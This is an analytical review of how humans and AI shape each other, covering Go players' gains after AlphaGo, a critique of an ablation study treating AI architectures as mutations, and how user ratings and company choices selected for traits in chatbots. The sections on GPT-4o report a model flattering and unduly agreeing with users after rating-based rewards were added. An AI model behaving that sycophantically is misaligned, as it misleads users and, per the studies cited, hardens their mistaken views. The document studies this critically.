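*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used a Go program to judge 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. The quality of the moves changed little for 66 years, then rose markedly after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016 and similar programs became available. Memorisation can't be the whole explanation, because quality also rose among the 60 per cent of moves that differed from the program's choice, and in replies to opponents who had just departed from that choice.

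*How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) found that players improved most early in the game and agreed more closely with the AI's suggestions. The review *Computers and chess masters* puts the gain at over half a percentage point within a year of the release of a free program, and about two points within two years. Younger players improved considerably more. For comparison, the average move by a Korean professional between 2014 and 2020 lowered the player's estimated chance of winning by 3.5 points relative to a program's choice.

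Novel moves improved more than other moves after 2016 but were still not better on average, which qualifies the claim that AI helped by encouraging novelty. Shin and colleagues identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody had played before. Before 2016, these novel moves scored 0.61 points lower than other moves on the study's quality index. They then improved by 1.11 points, compared with 0.60 for other moves, which left them 0.09 points behind.

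A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, such as better training. In *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, Shin, Kim and Kim (2021) compared players who had access to AI programs with South Korean players who had none during their 18 to 24 months of mandatory military service. Players with access improved significantly, while those without it did not. This is the best evidence that the programs caused the improvement, although the soldiers presumably also had less time to practise.

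Go players learned little from watching AlphaGo's moves. They improved more after October 2017, when Leela Zero, a free program, let them see which moves it had considered, how likely each was to win and how play might continue. A program's influence on people therefore seems to depend on how much of its reasoning they can inspect, as well as on its strength. But players could also consult Leela Zero, and not AlphaGo, whenever they liked, and it is hard to separate the effect of this access from the effect of seeing the program's reasoning.

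The change looks less dramatic in longer records. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, analysed the first two moves of 118,348 games played since 1600. Variety was lowest in 2012, four years before AlphaGo's victory, having declined as many small groups of players gave way to a few large ones. AI's arrival coincided with a moderate recovery in variety and a burst of change in openings, which peaked in 2018 before the pace of change returned to its earlier level. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) therefore warns against attributing convergence to AI without separating the effect of the programs from that of the networks through which players learned about them.

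*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) has a similar problem with timing. It measures how strongly unsettled areas of the board depend on one another in professional games from 1980 to 2026. This "tension" was highest in 2016–2019 and has stayed high, but it began rising after 2008. Go programs were improving then but were still weaker than the best professionals, who probably had little to learn from them.

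*Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) compares the days before and after changes to an online chess platform, only some of which affected its AI analysis feature. The variety of openings across the platform fell as players used more AI analysis. The changes that did not affect the feature serve as a control, which studies of a single event like AlphaGo's victory lack.

### Comparing AI architectures with mutations

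Spiro (2026), in *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures*, studies changes in AI itself, using 935 ablation experiments from 161 publications. In an ablation, researchers remove or alter one part of a model and measure the effect on its performance. Spiro treats each alteration as a mutation and the change in performance as its effect on fitness.

Researchers had removed a whole component in 568 of the experiments. Performance got worse in 68 per cent of these, changed little in 19 per cent and improved in 13 per cent. In the organisms Spiro used for comparison, 1 to 6 per cent of mutations are beneficial. Spiro concludes that AI architectures follow the same statistical laws as organisms, and that the higher beneficial share measures the advantage of deliberate search over blind mutation.

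The second conclusion doesn't follow, because researchers mostly run ablations to show that each part of a finished design is useful, not to improve the model. They expect performance to drop.

The 13 per cent figure is also doubtful. Spiro collected 140 of the experiments by hand and used an AI model to extract the other 795. All 140 involved removing a component, and none showed an improvement. The improvements must therefore all come from the other 428 removals, about 17 per cent of which showed one. Spiro attributes the difference to the AI model also finding substitutions, but the 568 removals do not include substitutions. The AI model might have misread measures on which a lower score is better, or the well-known papers Spiro read might have had fewer useless components.

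The biological side of the comparison is also weaker than it looks. Data on individual mutations were available for only two of the organisms, so Spiro generated artificial samples for the rest from published summaries. The closest matches in shape, fruit flies and yeast, both rely on artificial samples.

The study measures how well models perform, so even perfect data could not show selection, which depends on how often models are copied. Spiro also catalogues 125 named architectures, with bursts of new ones in 2017 and 2021, but this shows when researchers invented designs rather than which designs spread. Spiro interprets the patterns as a result of the range of workable designs, which would appear under either blind mutation or deliberate engineering. If so, the patterns can't be used to tell which process produced them. A test of selection would need to count how many later systems inherited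 each component and check whether the components that improved performance most were inherited more often.

### How user ratings rewarded flattery

Sycophancy, meaning flattery and undue agreement, is a better-documented case of people changing AI. If people even slightly prefer answers that agree with them, training a model on their judgments strengthens its tendency to agree.

OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later, after users complained that ChatGPT was praising almost anything they wrote. In May, OpenAI said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thought this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update had also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, so OpenAI could not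 attribute the sycophancy to the ratings alone.

Selection favoured flattery at two stages in this case. Ratings rewarded it during training, and OpenAI then released the new version partly because users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI reversed its decision within days, after public complaints. People can evidently reward flattery in single answers and still object to a model that flatters them all the time, so which traits are selected depends on which of these reactions a company measures.

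Experiments support the first part of this explanation. In a 2025 study by Myra Cheng and colleagues, participants rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality and were more willing to use the model again. Yet these answers made them more convinced that they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair it. Steve Rathje and colleagues found the same year that people preferred sycophantic chatbots to ones that challenged their views, and considered the sycophantic ones unbiased. However, a chatbot can easily be more appealing than one that argues with its users, and neither study followed people long enough to see whether they tired of the flattery.

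### The return of GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some described the older model as a friend or companion. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. He said GPT-5 performed better in most ways but admitted that the company had underestimated how much people valued some of GPT-4o's qualities.

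Users may have wanted the old model back for reasons other than flattery, although OpenAI had reported that GPT-5 was less sycophantic. The system that chose between versions of GPT-5 had failed on launch day, which made the new model seem less capable, and people had built habits and working methods around the old one. Warmth is also different from flattery, although a user may find them hard to tell apart.

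GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT for about six more months, until OpenAI retired it on 13 February 2026. The company said only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. That figure probably understates its popularity, because people without a subscription could not select it. If one user in twenty had access, for example, 0.1 per cent of all users would be 2 per cent of those who could choose it.

OpenAI also said that feedback from GPT-4o's supporters had influenced the personality of later models. Their attachment therefore kept one design in use for longer and helped pass some of its style on to its successors. This case is closer to strict coevolution than the others, because the model changed what some users wanted and those users then affected which traits survived. It also resembles the human restoration in Lo and Zhao's growth model, but here people were responding to a company's decision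 rather than a technical failure, and they rewarded a model they liked whether or not it had benefited them.

### Selection by users, companies and regulators

The protests over GPT-4o came from people who cared enough to complain. Users' ordinary choices are harder to explain, because a model's price, capability and style usually change together. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many competing models, reported in 2025 that models priced 10 per cent lower had only about 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more use. This compares different models, and expensive ones are often more capable, so a price cut on an otherwise unchanged model could have a much larger effect.

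Companies that buy AI seem to care most about capability. In a 2025 survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, 11 per cent of respondents had switched suppliers in the previous year, while 66 per cent had moved to a newer model from their existing supplier. Menlo Ventures has invested in Anthropic, so it has an interest in how people see this market. If the figures are roughly right, much of the competition is between successive models from the same developer. The developer then has a large influence on which designs spread, because it decides which models to offer and when to withdraw them.

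Neither source isolates the effect of a model's safety record or its agreeableness. A buyer may avoid a model after a dangerous failure, or may never hear about the failure.

Regulators select differently, by closing a market to a product until its developer changes it. After Italy's data-protection authority intervened at the end of March 2023, ChatGPT was unavailable there for about four weeks, and OpenAI restored access after adding privacy information and an age check. The episode shows that regulators can change a design, but it is little evidence of whether they favour honest or helpful models, because the authority's concerns were personal data and children.

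Developers could answer many of these questions with data they already have. They routinely assign users at random to different versions of a model, which gives them the control group that outside researchers lack, but they rarely publish the results. The withdrawn GPT-4o update shows that random assignment is not enough if a trial is short and measures only immediate approval. A more useful trial would change one trait at a time, keep the price the same, and record over several months which users stayed and whether the model's advice had helped them.
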